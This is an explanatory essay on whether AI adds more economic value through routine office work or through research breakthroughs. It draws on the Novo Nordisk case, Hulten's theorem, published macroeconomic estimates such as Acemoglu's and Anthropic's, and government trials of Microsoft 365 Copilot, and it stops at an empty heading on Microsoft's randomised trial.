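# Whether AI is worth more for routine office work than for breakthroughs

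## What routine work, breakthroughs and economic value mean

Large organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) for paperwork, such as summarising meetings, drafting letters and reports, and filling in standard forms. They also use it, or hope to, on hard problems in research, engineering and software, where a good answer could be worth a great deal. Much of this work now relies on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write and revise text on request. Economists, executives and commentators disagree about which use is worth more. The answer affects how much to spend on AI, which models to buy, and how soon to expect the spending to show up in profits and national income.

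The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, does both routine office work and breakthrough research. Before regulators approve a drug, they require clinical study reports, which describe how a trial was run and what it found and can be hundreds of pages long. According to Wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants* (2025), Novo Nordisk drafts these reports with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and drafting time fell from about 15 weeks to less than 10 minutes, while the company's yearly bill for Claude was less than one writer's salary. Anthropic, which sells Claude, gives the original drafting time as "10+ weeks" in its customer story *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*.

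Novo Nordisk also uses AI to look for new drugs. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, Novo Nordisk is working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on supercomputing for drug discovery, and about 17,000 of its employees use an in-house chat assistant, NNGPT. NNGPT is similar to an office assistant, a general-purpose AI tool built into email, documents and meetings, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

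Success at either routine work or breakthroughs does little for the other. In February 2026 BioWorld reported that Novo Nordisk's next obesity drug, CagriSema, had failed to show in a head-to-head trial that it was no worse than Eli Lilly's Zepbound. The company's shares fell. Faster drafting could not have changed the trial result, though a better drug would still have needed the paperwork done before it could be sold.

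### Routine office work

Routine office work, or drudge work, is reading, summarising, drafting, formatting and filing where the person starting the task already knows what the finished work should look like. These tasks closely match the capabilities that *Skill Deprioritization*, a paper on how organisations divide up work in the age of generative AI, attributes to language models: summarising and translating text, drafting emails, memos and reports, and pulling together information from several sources.

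Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, asks what such work is for. In the essay "The Management Singularity", Farrell describes language models as engines for summarising vast amounts of information and making it useful, which he calls the hardest challenge facing governments and big businesses. Surveilled's *AI and the Management Singularity* (2025), a newsletter summary of the essay, lists the four uses Farrell expects large organisations to make of the models.

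Microtasks are the smallest. One worker hands over one tedious job, such as turning a messy email thread into a table.

Knowledge maps are usable but imperfect summaries of what an organisation holds in its files. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that these maps are appealing because large organisations do not know what information they have. Paperwork in a Nebraska field office might matter when combined with statistics from Florida and national data from the suburbs of Washington, but normally nobody combines them. A language model can do so once the sources are machine-readable, though some detail is always lost, and statistical models handle rare cases worse than common ones.

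Farrell's third use is writing ritual documents, which people in organisations produce because the occasion demands them. Programmable Mutter's *There's a killer app for Large Language Models* presents an *Economist* article in which Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade compare the models to prayer wheels, the Buddhist devices that repeat a prayer mechanically. Their examples are boilerplate, mandatory statements and end-of-year reports. One of Farrell's friends spent hours on a thoughtful diversity statement that work required, then had ChatGPT write another for comparison. The friend submitted the handmade version but suspected that the employer would have preferred ChatGPT's bland one. Farrell and Fourcade also see a drawback, because some rituals exist to make a person think. A manager who writes a performance review has to form a judgement of the employee, and an employee who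 suspects that software wrote the review has less reason to respect it.

Translation, the last of the four, means carrying goals and requirements between departments that use different jargon. *Most Work is Translation*, by the newsletter writer aparnacd, follows a soap formula as it becomes a bar that a factory can make, then a marketing claim, a stock item in a shop and finally a line in the accounts. Farrell and Shalizi point to the US armed services, whose branches use words so differently that the Department of Defense runs a Terminology Program. They think automatic translation would do more good than harm there, but warn that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate. A smooth translation would hide those differences until the branches had to act together.

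Of the uses Farrell lists, microtasks and ritual documents easily fit the definition of routine office work. Knowledge maps and translation start from the same dull materials, but they affect how well an organisation coordinates, which is where Farrell expects any large change to come. In June 2025 the Surveilled summary judged that large organisations had reached microtasks at best, and only through individual workers. So evidence that office assistants speed up emails covers only part of Farrell's list.

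### Frontier capability and breakthroughs

Frontier capability is what only the strongest current models can do. A breakthrough is a new result, method or product, as opposed to existing work done faster. People often confuse the two because AI companies advertise them together, but either can occur without the other.

A breakthrough can come from a narrow system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cannot draft a memo, but a reader who commented on Farrell's essay at Programmable Mutter cited it as an example of doing something that had been impossible. The reader contrasted this with doing something more cheaply, which is how they classed most use of language models.

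A strong model can also do routine work. When Novo Nordisk's use of Claude for clinical study reports made the news in February 2025, coverage emphasized that AI had finally become reliable enough for sensitive documents. Writing these reports was then close to the limit of what models could do, but it was still routine work. A task also stops being frontier work once cheaper models can do it, even if the task itself hasn't changed. Crediting a gain to frontier capability therefore requires checking whether last year's model, or a cheaper one, would have done the job.

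Ordinary computer code is hard to classify. Most of it is routine in that it follows a known pattern, such as a form that saves its entries to a database or a script that renames files. Yet it takes a specialist to write, and coding is one of the fields people cite when they argue for the strongest models. In *Do We Need AI to Revolutionize Work?*, written around 2024, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that language models would not by themselves transform office productivity, but he made an exception for ready-to-use code. It seems best to treat ordinary code as existing work done faster in a specialised field. It can need frontier capability when the program is large, but it counts as a breakthrough only when the method is new.

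Whether software is doing routine work depends on what it contributes, and the type of document it helps produce is a poor guide to that. A clinical note, the doctor's record of a visit, has a fixed layout of complaint, findings and plan. Software that listens to the conversation and fills in the layout is doing routine work. Software that suggests a diagnosis the doctor had missed is not, though the finished note may look the same.

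Literature reviews are harder still to classify. Summarising forty published papers is routine, but some discoveries begin when someone notices that two of those papers, from different fields, each hold half of an answer. Farrell and Shalizi cite a 2024 essay by Daniel Berliner on a similar job, sorting public comments on government plans. Berliner found that language models were good at grouping common themes but weak at catching the rare, specific comment that would teach officials something new. That kind of rare, specific finding is also the part of a literature review that matters to a researcher. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this weakness is better treated as something to check for than as a fixed limit.

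One use of AI at Novo Nordisk falls on the border between routine work and breakthroughs. Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk* describes an AI agent, a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, which cuts the analysis of clinical data from weeks to minutes. Teams used to spend months on a hypothesis and often found too little evidence to continue. With the agent, experts can drop weak ideas sooner and test more hypotheses. Each analysis is existing work done faster. But if one of the extra hypotheses leads to a treatment nobody had thought of, the breakthrough will have depended on a routine gain, and no accounting rule will cleanly divide the credit between the two.

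### Five measures of value

People who say that AI is "worth" something may have any of five quantities in mind.

Time saved is the minutes of work a task no longer takes, whether or not anyone uses those minutes to produce something. It is the easiest measure to collect, because researchers can survey workers about it. Output is what the organisation produces, such as claims settled, invoices sent or drugs submitted for approval. Labour productivity is output per hour worked.

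Profit is revenue minus costs. Company surveys usually ask about operating profit, or earnings before interest and tax (EBIT). Profit can rise without output rising, as when a firm uses an AI tool to produce the same amount with fewer staff. But if its competitors all buy the same tool, the firm may have to pass the saving on to customers.

National income adds up the whole economy, so sales that one company takes from another largely cancel out. Economists ask whether AI brings a level effect (a one-time rise in output) or a growth effect (a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate of output). They also separate out total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital.

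Economic value also includes spillovers, which are benefits from an innovation that go to people other than the innovator, such as a rival who copies a method or a patient whose extra years of health are worth far more than the price of the pills. Breakthroughs tend to have large spillovers because others can reuse an idea, whereas a tidier memo has almost none.

Novo Nordisk's study reports show how much these measures can differ. The drop from 15 weeks to 10 minutes looks enormous but probably overstates the time saved, because the 15 weeks likely included waiting for data and comments, and the 10 minutes covers producing a draft but not checking it. The gain in output could be zero. Sadam and Roy of Reuters reported in May 2026 that, according to Novo Nordisk executive John Dawber, a year and a half might historically have passed between the last patient's last visit and the first filing.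 Fifteen weeks is about a fifth of that. If colleagues are still cleaning data or settling conclusions while the writers draft, a faster draft does not move the filing date. The trade article *Beyond Faster Drafts*, in Clinical Leader, also makes the point that faster drafts aren't faster submissions. The slow step is then a bottleneck, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

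Novo Nordisk's own goal implies the same. Sadam and Roy write that the company aims to cut the time it takes to bring drugs to market by up to two-thirds. If that means the same year and a half, the cut would save up to about 52 weeks, more than three times what eliminating the drafting step could save. So the company is also applying AI to safety data and commercial analysis.

If the filing date does move earlier, profit could rise a great deal, because each extra month on sale brings in revenue. Holmes reports in *Ozempic Maker Says AI Agents Are Shortening Its Clinical Trials* that Novo Nordisk expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from AI agents that take weeks or months off starting and finishing trials. National income would rise little if the drug only won patients from Eli Lilly, but it would rise more if the drug helped people whom no existing drug helped. Those patients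 would also gain health benefits worth more than what anyone paid for the drug.

### The two positions

People who think AI is worth more for routine work point first to its volume. Every large organisation spends much of its effort moving information around, current models handle that well, and nobody has to discover anything first. Novo Nordisk's Claude bill suggests that the tools can cost little compared with salaries. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) compares language models to steam power, which made mechanical work cheap, and semiconductors, which made arithmetic cheap, and argues that the models make general-purpose thinking cheap. Ftrain's *AI Is a Power Tool for Bureaucracy Freaks* suggests that models are good at this work because they have absorbed the abundant online guidance on dealing with banks, governments and big companies.

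In an interview with Schell, *Regulatory's AI Payoff Is Showing Up In The Least Glamorous Places*, industry insider Steve Gens says the early gains from AI in drug regulation have come from unglamorous, high-volume work, and that mature processes and good data matter more than software. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in DeLong's *Rashomon-AI*, observes that companies have shown they will pay for software that makes their employees more productive. His view only partly supports the case for routine work, because in the same passage Thompson also anticipates agents that replace workers outright and ever more computing power to make those agents good enough.

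Farrell writes that if language models transform anything, it will be in the "apparently boring ways" of the filing cabinet and the spreadsheet. This is more guarded than admirers of the claim sometimes suggest. Farrell is predicting the form a transformation would take, without claiming here that one has begun or that anybody is making money from it yet.

Those who favor using the strongest models on hard problems reply that the value of faster paperwork is limited. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *AI, tools and transformation*, agrees that companies are full of boring, repetitive tasks and expects AI to automate many of them. But he argues that every earlier platform shift mattered in the end because of the new things it made possible. Newport adds that speeding up administrative tasks tends to attract more of them, which leaves people busier and no more productive.

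A few breakthroughs could be worth more than a very large number of saved office hours. An hour saved is gained only once, while a new drug, algorithm or material can be used indefinitely by everyone who learns how to make it. Supporters of this argument also point to software and security, where skilled time is expensive and a somewhat better model can finish a job that a weaker one leaves half done. Those gains depend on frontier capability, but most of them are not breakthroughs.

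Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, belong to neither camp. They write about the adoption lag, the delay between a technology becoming usable and affecting an organisation's results. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell sums up their view as "bottlenecks all the way down" and repeats their example of air traffic control, many parts of which still run on mid-twentieth-century technology. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, poor returns so far are only weak evidence against either camp.

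The case for routine work includes two separate claims. The first is that today's tools, applied to summaries and drafts, return more than they cost. The second is that most of AI's value will come from automating labour broadly. The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett hold this view, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI place their hopes in AI-driven research. The second claim concerns future systems that could do most paid work, much of which no office assistant touches. Either claim could be true without the other, so a company survey that finds profit in drafting tools is weak evidence about broad automation, and a growth model that favours broad automation cannot show whether this year's Copilot licences paid for themselves. Broad automation would also need models far more capable than an email assistant requires, so anyone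 who argues for it is arguing for frontier capability too.

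## How much routine office work there is to automate

The case for using AI on routine office work is that a modest saving on enough paid hours would add up to a large sum. Official statistics don't directly count the hours spent on such work. Economists estimate them from lists of the tasks in each job, and AI companies count what people ask their models to do at work.

### What the task lists show

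The standard list of the tasks in each occupation is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. In 2024 Eloundou and colleagues graded those tasks by how much of each one generative AI could do, and most later estimates build on their grades. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, combined the grades with wage data for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon estimates that AI could do 75.5% of the tasks in office and administrative support, 68.4% in business and finance, 49.9% in management and 8.9% in construction. Work that AI could do accounts for about 40% of US labour income.

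Forty per cent is far too high as a measure of routine work, because Arnon counts a task as exposed if AI could do at least half of it. That includes 62.6% of programmers' tasks and nearly half of what lawyers do, and few people would call all of that work routine.

O*NET also misses some routine work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot with the work that O*NET attributes to banking, consulting and manufacturing. Editing documents took up a far larger share of Copilot use than of the listed work. The paper suggests this is probably because only a few jobs, such as copy editing, have editing as an official duty, though people in many jobs do it. Similarly, if a loan officer spent an hour a day on emails, O*NET would list the loan assessments but not the emails.

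Office work is a smaller part of all US labour than Copilot use suggests. Getting information and making decisions account for more than a quarter of what Copilot users are trying to do, but only 6% of labour. Handling objects and general physical activity make up 23% of labour, and Counts and colleagues found effectively no Copilot use for them. Even in banking, about 37% of the work consists of activities that hardly ever came up in Copilot chats, such as negotiating contracts, and in consulting the figure was 47%.

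### What people hand to AI at work

The best support for the view that AI is worth more for routine work comes from an OpenAI paper, *Work at the Frontier* (2026). Chin and Richmond sorted more than 800,000 work messages sent to ChatGPT by US users in eight occupation groups, from finance to design. They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic, meaning work common to many jobs, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned another occupation. Generic work is somewhat broader than routine work, since it would also include writing a difficult memo to the board.

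Microsoft's data look similar, but they cover only prompts from Copilot's chat window. Counts and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of these prompts asked Copilot to edit text, and that editing and looking things up together made up almost 60%. Between June and September 2025, the share asking Copilot to refine text rose from under 22% to 28.5%, while the share requesting information fell from 38% to 33%. Summaries, planning and meetings made up only about 7%. That seems low for an office assistant, but the data leave out people who summarised an email thread from inside Outlook.

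Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) classifies 49% of Copilot chats as supporting "cognitive work", such as analysing information and solving problems, against 19% for working with people, 17% for producing documents and other outputs, and 15% for finding information. This figure and the editing figure can both be right, because Counts and colleagues labelled individual prompts, while the 49% comes from labelling the purpose of whole conversations. Someone who asks Copilot to tighten a paragraph in a hiring recommendation is editing, and is also making a decision about a candidate. Microsoft sells Copilot, and "cognitive work" is the more flattering label, but a reader who relies only on the editing figure will overstate how routine the work is.

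In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified the outputs of work conversations with Claude. Documents and reports made up 20%, followed by explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%). Businesses that build Claude into their own systems use it more for computing than for office work. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) put computing tasks at 46% of that traffic and office and administrative tasks at 13%, up three percentage points in three months. Correcting software errors accounted for one record in ten.

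These figures are all shares of messages, but the argument about volume depends on shares of hours. In a count of messages, an email that saved someone five minutes counts as much as an analysis that saved an afternoon. Anthropic's June data allow a rough correction. A conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as much computing as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as much. If computing even loosely tracks the amount of human work involved, counts of conversations overstate how much of that work is small routine jobs. Most requests to AI at work are probably routine, but routine jobs may account for well under half of the hours of work involved.

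### Hulten's theorem

To get from hours to national income, economists use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes more productive, total output rises by about that activity's share of total spending multiplied by the size of the improvement. For AI this becomes:

gain in total output ≈ share of total cost affected × proportional saving

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%.

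Suppose an economy spends $100, $20 of it on paperwork. If paperwork becomes 10% cheaper, $2 worth of people and equipment is free to make something else. Output rises by about $2, or 2%, provided those people and equipment are put to work that is as valuable as before. The theorem is exact only for small changes, because a large fall in the cost of paperwork also changes how much of it people want and its share of spending.

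Assumed figures show the size of the effect for routine office work:

- Wages make up 60% of output.
- Office staff earn half of all wages, so their pay comes to 30% of output.
- Routine tasks take 15% of their time, which costs 4.5% of output.
- AI saves 25% of the cost of those tasks, or 1.125% of output if everybody uses it.
- Half of the staff use it, which leaves a gain of about 0.56%.

In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States, a 0.56% gain is about $170 billion of extra output every year. Output rises by 0.56% once and stays at that higher level, but the gain doesn't compound from year to year.

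Some of the assumptions are better supported than others. Arnon reviewed seven studies of generative AI at work, which found gains of around 10% to 55%, and also settled on about 25% for today's tools. On adoption, Arnon found that new workplace technologies have typically reached 40–50% of workers by the end of their first decade. Counts and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 19% used it weekly, so assuming that half of office staff used AI regularly was generous then. The 15% for routine tasks has the least support, because neither the task lists nor the usage logs measure it.

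The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Example | Lower value → gain | Higher value → gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 50% → 0.47% | 70% → 0.66% |
| Office staff's share of wages | 50% | 35% → 0.39% | 65% → 0.73% |
| Routine tasks' share of their time | 15% | 5% → 0.19% | 30% → 1.13% |
| Saving on those tasks | 25% | 10% → 0.23% | 50% → 1.13% |
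| Share of staff using the tool | 50% | 25% → 0.28% | 90% → 1.01% |

The wage figures can't vary much, so the disagreement is mostly about the last three rows of the table. The gain is under 0.04% of output if all three are at their lower values and about 4% if they are at their higher values. That is a hundredfold range, even though no single value in the table is absurd.

### Published estimates

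The best-known estimate, from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is also one of the lowest. Acemoglu treated 20% of US labour tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that businesses could profitably hand over 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the labour cost savings in two early experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service, and got 27%. Since these tasks also use equipment and software, this came to 14.4% of total costs. Under Hulten's theorem, multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise in US total factor productivity over ten years.

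Acemoglu treated even that as an upper bound, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success. If 27% of the exposed work is harder, and AI saves only a quarter as much on it, the gain falls to 0.53%. With extra investment, national income would rise somewhat more than productivity, for a total increase of 0.93–1.16% under Acemoglu's main assumption. Acemoglu wrote in Fortune (2024) that large gains in fields such as medicine would need much more reliable models than those available at the time.

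The 23% is the weakest of these inputs for office work. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises. In one example, a bakery's five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, much less than a custom vision system would cost. An AI office assistant needs far less customising, since the same product drafts emails for a bakery and a bank. The vision researchers estimated that if suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be worth its cost for up to 88% of the work, measured by wages. Replacing 23% with 88% in Acemoglu's calculation raises the result from 0.66% to about 2.5%.

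Arnon kept Acemoglu's 23% but raised the exposed share from about 20% to 40%. Both economists used the same grades from Eloundou and colleagues, and their exposed shares differ mainly because they interpreted one grade differently. That grade covered tasks of which AI could do 50–90%, and Eloundou and colleagues elsewhere gave it a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half the task, which was below his cut-off, so he left those tasks out. Arnon included them with a weight of 70%. Arnon also expected the labour saving to grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and allowed for slow adoption. Arnon estimated that AI would raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, with the largest yearly boost, about 0.2 percentage points, in the early 2030s.

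Anthropic's first estimate was far higher. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for tasks in 100,000 conversations, how long each would take a person (about 90 minutes on average) and how much of that time AI saved (about 80%). Anthropic concluded that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If AI saves 80% of the time on tasks that fill 20% of paid hours, it frees 16% of all hours. The other 84% then produce what 100% used to, which raises output per hour by 19%, or about 1.75% a year for ten years.

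Acemoglu estimated total factor productivity, not labour productivity. On his measure, Anthropic's figure was 1.1 points a year, against his 0.06, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*. *AI Economics* (2026) shows that both estimates have AI affecting 18–20% of the wage bill, but they differ on how much labour it saves per task and whether using it is cost-effective. Anthropic applied no cost filter, reasoning that people would not bring a task to Claude unless it was worthwhile. Dropping Acemoglu's 23% cost filter multiplies the result by more than four, and raising the labour saving from 27% to 80% roughly triples it. Together these changes explain most of the gap.

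Both changes are open to question. One programmer's use of Claude for a task shows that it can be worthwhile for that programmer, but not that it is worthwhile across the occupation. The 80% also depends on Claude's guesses about how long people take, and controlled trials have found smaller savings. In January 2026, Anthropic lowered its estimate to account for tasks that Claude failed, from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 1.2 by the figures in *AI Economics*. The Decoder reports that Claude succeeded on about 60% of business requests involving less than an hour of work and about 45% of those over five hours. These success rates are for models from late 2025, so the right discount for today's models is probably smaller.

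*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a still larger productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's. It starts from similar assumptions, that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI and that labour makes up 57% of their cost, but multiplies these by a much larger productivity gain on each task, 175.1%. The paper projects that gain from experiments in which each year of progress in frontier models cut the time people needed by 8%.

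Other estimates fall in between, but many of them include gains beyond doing existing tasks at lower cost. A table by the investment firm Apollo in *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (Apollo Academy, 2026) lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2–0.4 points a year, with AI boosting innovation as well as doing existing work. Baily and colleagues reach 0.5 points at the peak by assuming AI spreads as information technology did in the late 1990s. Even Acemoglu's exposed tasks include programming and other skilled work, so an estimate for routine office work alone would be smaller than any of these figures.

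### Whether the cost of the work caps the gain

Multiplying a share by a saving also sets a ceiling, because an organisation can't save more on paperwork than it spends on it. In the worked example, routine tasks cost 4.5% of output, so AI that did all of them for nothing, for every office worker, would save 4.5% of output. This is the main reason people who favour breakthroughs think the value of routine automation is limited. The ceiling also casts doubt on the 20% in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Labour on the exposed tasks costs about 11% of output there (19.9% × 57%). Even if that labour became free, the economy could make only about 13% more with the resources it has. Reaching 20% would require people to buy much more of the cheaper work, yet the paper assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed.

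People buy more of something when it gets cheaper, which would add to the gain from automation. Suppose a firm orders 100 meeting summaries a month, each taking $20 of staff time. If AI cuts the cost to $15, the firm saves $500. If it then orders 200, each extra summary must be worth less than $20, or the firm would have ordered it before, and at least $15, or it wouldn't order it now. Each extra summary therefore brings a net benefit of between $0 and $5, and all 100 together bring perhaps $250. Doubling the volume raises the gain by half, which would turn the 0.56% in the worked example into about 0.84%. That is still far from transforming the economy, and it assumes that somebody wants the extra summaries. Newport worries that faster administration attracts more administration, much of which would be worth very little.

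Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that Anthropic processed more contracts and closed more sales per representative as AI agents spread through the company. Individual employees also produced more after they took up new AI tools. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so human attention became the bottleneck. Demand for Anthropic's products was also growing very fast, so it is hard to know how much of the rise in sales came from the agents.

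A stronger reply is that agents widen the set of tasks AI can help with, which raises the ceiling. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 70.2% of a sample of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, had given it at least one job by May 2026 that would take a person more than an hour. About a quarter had given it a job that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated those times, and people who choose to use Codex aren't typical office workers. Still, the number of individual users who aren't developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. If agents raised the share of office time that AI can help with from 15% to 30%, the gain in the worked example would double to 1.13%.

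Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which reports on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also suggests that a fixed list of tasks leaves out some of AI's value. The companies said that their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it, and Acemoglu's calculation leaves out most of this. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply to his paper, goes through the four channels by which he says AI can raise productivity. His 0.66% figure covers two of them, the automation of existing tasks and help for workers who still do them. It omits improvements to work that machines already do, as well as new tasks. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could add significantly more, though he expects some of them, such as online manipulation, to do harm.

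But much of the work that agents make it possible to automate isn't routine. In OpenAI's data, people who used ChatGPT for another occupation's work were often calculating financial figures, fixing software or creating marketing material. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. An eight-hour job that an agent finishes alone is also much more demanding than tidying an email, and models could not do such jobs reliably until recently. Agents may well increase the potential savings, but largely by taking on specialists' work, which needs stronger models than drafting and filing do.

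## How much time office assistants save

In the worked example above, AI cut the cost of routine tasks by 25%, and those tasks filled 15% of an office worker's time. A person who used the tool would therefore save 3.75% of the working week, or about 18 minutes of an eight-hour day. Several governments and Microsoft have tried to measure the actual saving by giving Microsoft 365 Copilot to thousands of people. Their estimates range from under three minutes a day to about an hour.

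Much of that spread comes from how each study measured time. Nobody can observe how long a task would have taken without AI, so researchers can ask users to guess or compare them with similar people who don't have the tool. A better method is to assign the tool at random, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

### Asking the people who have the tool

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 UK civil servants in 12 organisations had Copilot licences. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year.

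That average comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a band for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". Analysts used the midpoint of each band except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. About 17% of respondents had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving more than half an hour.

About 36% of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who answered, 2% had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders didn't use it in a typical month. If everyone who didn't answer saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but because the survey mostly reached users, the true average could still be well below 26 minutes.

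The Australian government had earlier run a similar six-month trial, announced in November 2023, when Copilot was new (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024). Participants estimated that they saved around an hour a day when summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. Savings were largest for junior and middle grades and for IT staff. Participants saw almost no effect on communication, and up to 7% said that Copilot added time to some activities, partly because they had to check and edit its output.

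The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that those participants had volunteered. It received 1,556 responses to its survey before the trial but 831 to the one afterwards. Only one in three participants used Copilot every day, so an hour a day can't be a typical saving across everyone with a licence.

In the UK, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot, and 86% of the Australians wanted to keep it. This is good evidence that Copilot made work more pleasant, but not that it saved time. A person who hates taking minutes might want to keep Copilot even if checking its minutes took as long as writing them.

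### Comparing users with non-users

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, went further by also surveying staff who had no Copilot licence. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compares 1,716 of the department's 3,549 licence holders with 2,535 other staff of similar grades and business areas. Government economists asked both groups about eight routine tasks, including writing emails, searching for information and summarising meetings. After using regression to adjust for differences between the groups in age, grade, job and interest in AI, they estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

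The 19-minute figure can't be compared with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial, because it is the average daily saving per task across the eight tasks. The estimates for single tasks range from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 25 for emails and 26 for searching. Together they add up to 155 minutes a day, or about a third of a working day. When the department asked users how much time Copilot saved them each day, most gave a much lower figure. Of those asked, 27% said under half an hour, 33% said between half an hour and an hour, and 30% said more than an hour.

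The estimate also depends heavily on the economists' adjustment for interest in AI. Without it, the saving was only 10 to 12 minutes, rather than 19. The increase is unexpected, because volunteers' enthusiasm would normally inflate a result. The department's explanation is that keen staff spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they enjoy refining an email or digging for information, so a plain comparison understates how much time Copilot saves them.

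That is possible, but the department asked people how interested they had been in Copilot only after months of using it, and a good experience may have changed how they remembered their earlier interest. Licence holders and non-holders also differed more on this question than on any other in the survey, which leaves few similar people to compare.

The lower estimate of 10 to 12 minutes per task seems at least as credible as 19.

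The department handed out licences first come, first served, often on a manager's or colleague's nomination, and it took no measurements before the trial. It gave no licences to front-line staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so the result applies to head-office work.

### Diaries that count wasted work

People also use a new tool for things they didn't need to do. The Department for Business and Trade tried to allow for this in a three-month pilot with 1,000 licences. It gave about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary for one week, mostly in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they had used its output, and whether they would have done the task at all without it.

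If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes making a picture for a newsletter and guesses that it would otherwise have taken two hours. A simple calculation gives a saving of 90 minutes. But if the newsletter would normally have had no picture, the department recorded a loss of 30 minutes.

| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after corrections |
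|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

After the corrections, the time saved on drafting hardly changes, because people needed the drafts and used them. The time saved on brainstorming falls by three quarters, and images go from one of the better uses to one of the worst. Scheduling saved no time even before the corrections.

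Multiplying the average time saved on each task by the number of times people recorded it gives a rough total. Each diarist saved about 56 minutes per working day without the corrections, and about 24 with them. The corrected figure may be slightly too low, since it treats every extra task as worthless, and some of the extra brainstorming was presumably useful.

The diaries still depend on guesses about how long a task would have taken, so the department also watched six staff with Copilot and five without do the same short tasks. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had produced them. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, against nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. Emails took both groups almost exactly as long, though the Copilot versions scored higher for quality. In Excel, Copilot users were over four minutes slower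 and made more mistakes, although staff who kept diaries had reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. Copilot users finished PowerPoint slides almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for the others.

Eleven people are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and some may have been better at Excel than others. Still, the results match the diaries on the main point, that Copilot saves a lot of time on condensing long documents and very little on a single email.

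The 24-minute figure probably reflects the more engaged users. Volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries, and each diarist recorded nearly five tasks in the week. Microsoft's usage dashboard showed an average of 72 Copilot actions per licence holder over the pilot's 63 working days, or just over one a day. A single task can easily take several actions, so the typical licence holder must have used Copilot for fewer tasks than the diarists did. The department also found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity.

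### Microsoft's randomised trial

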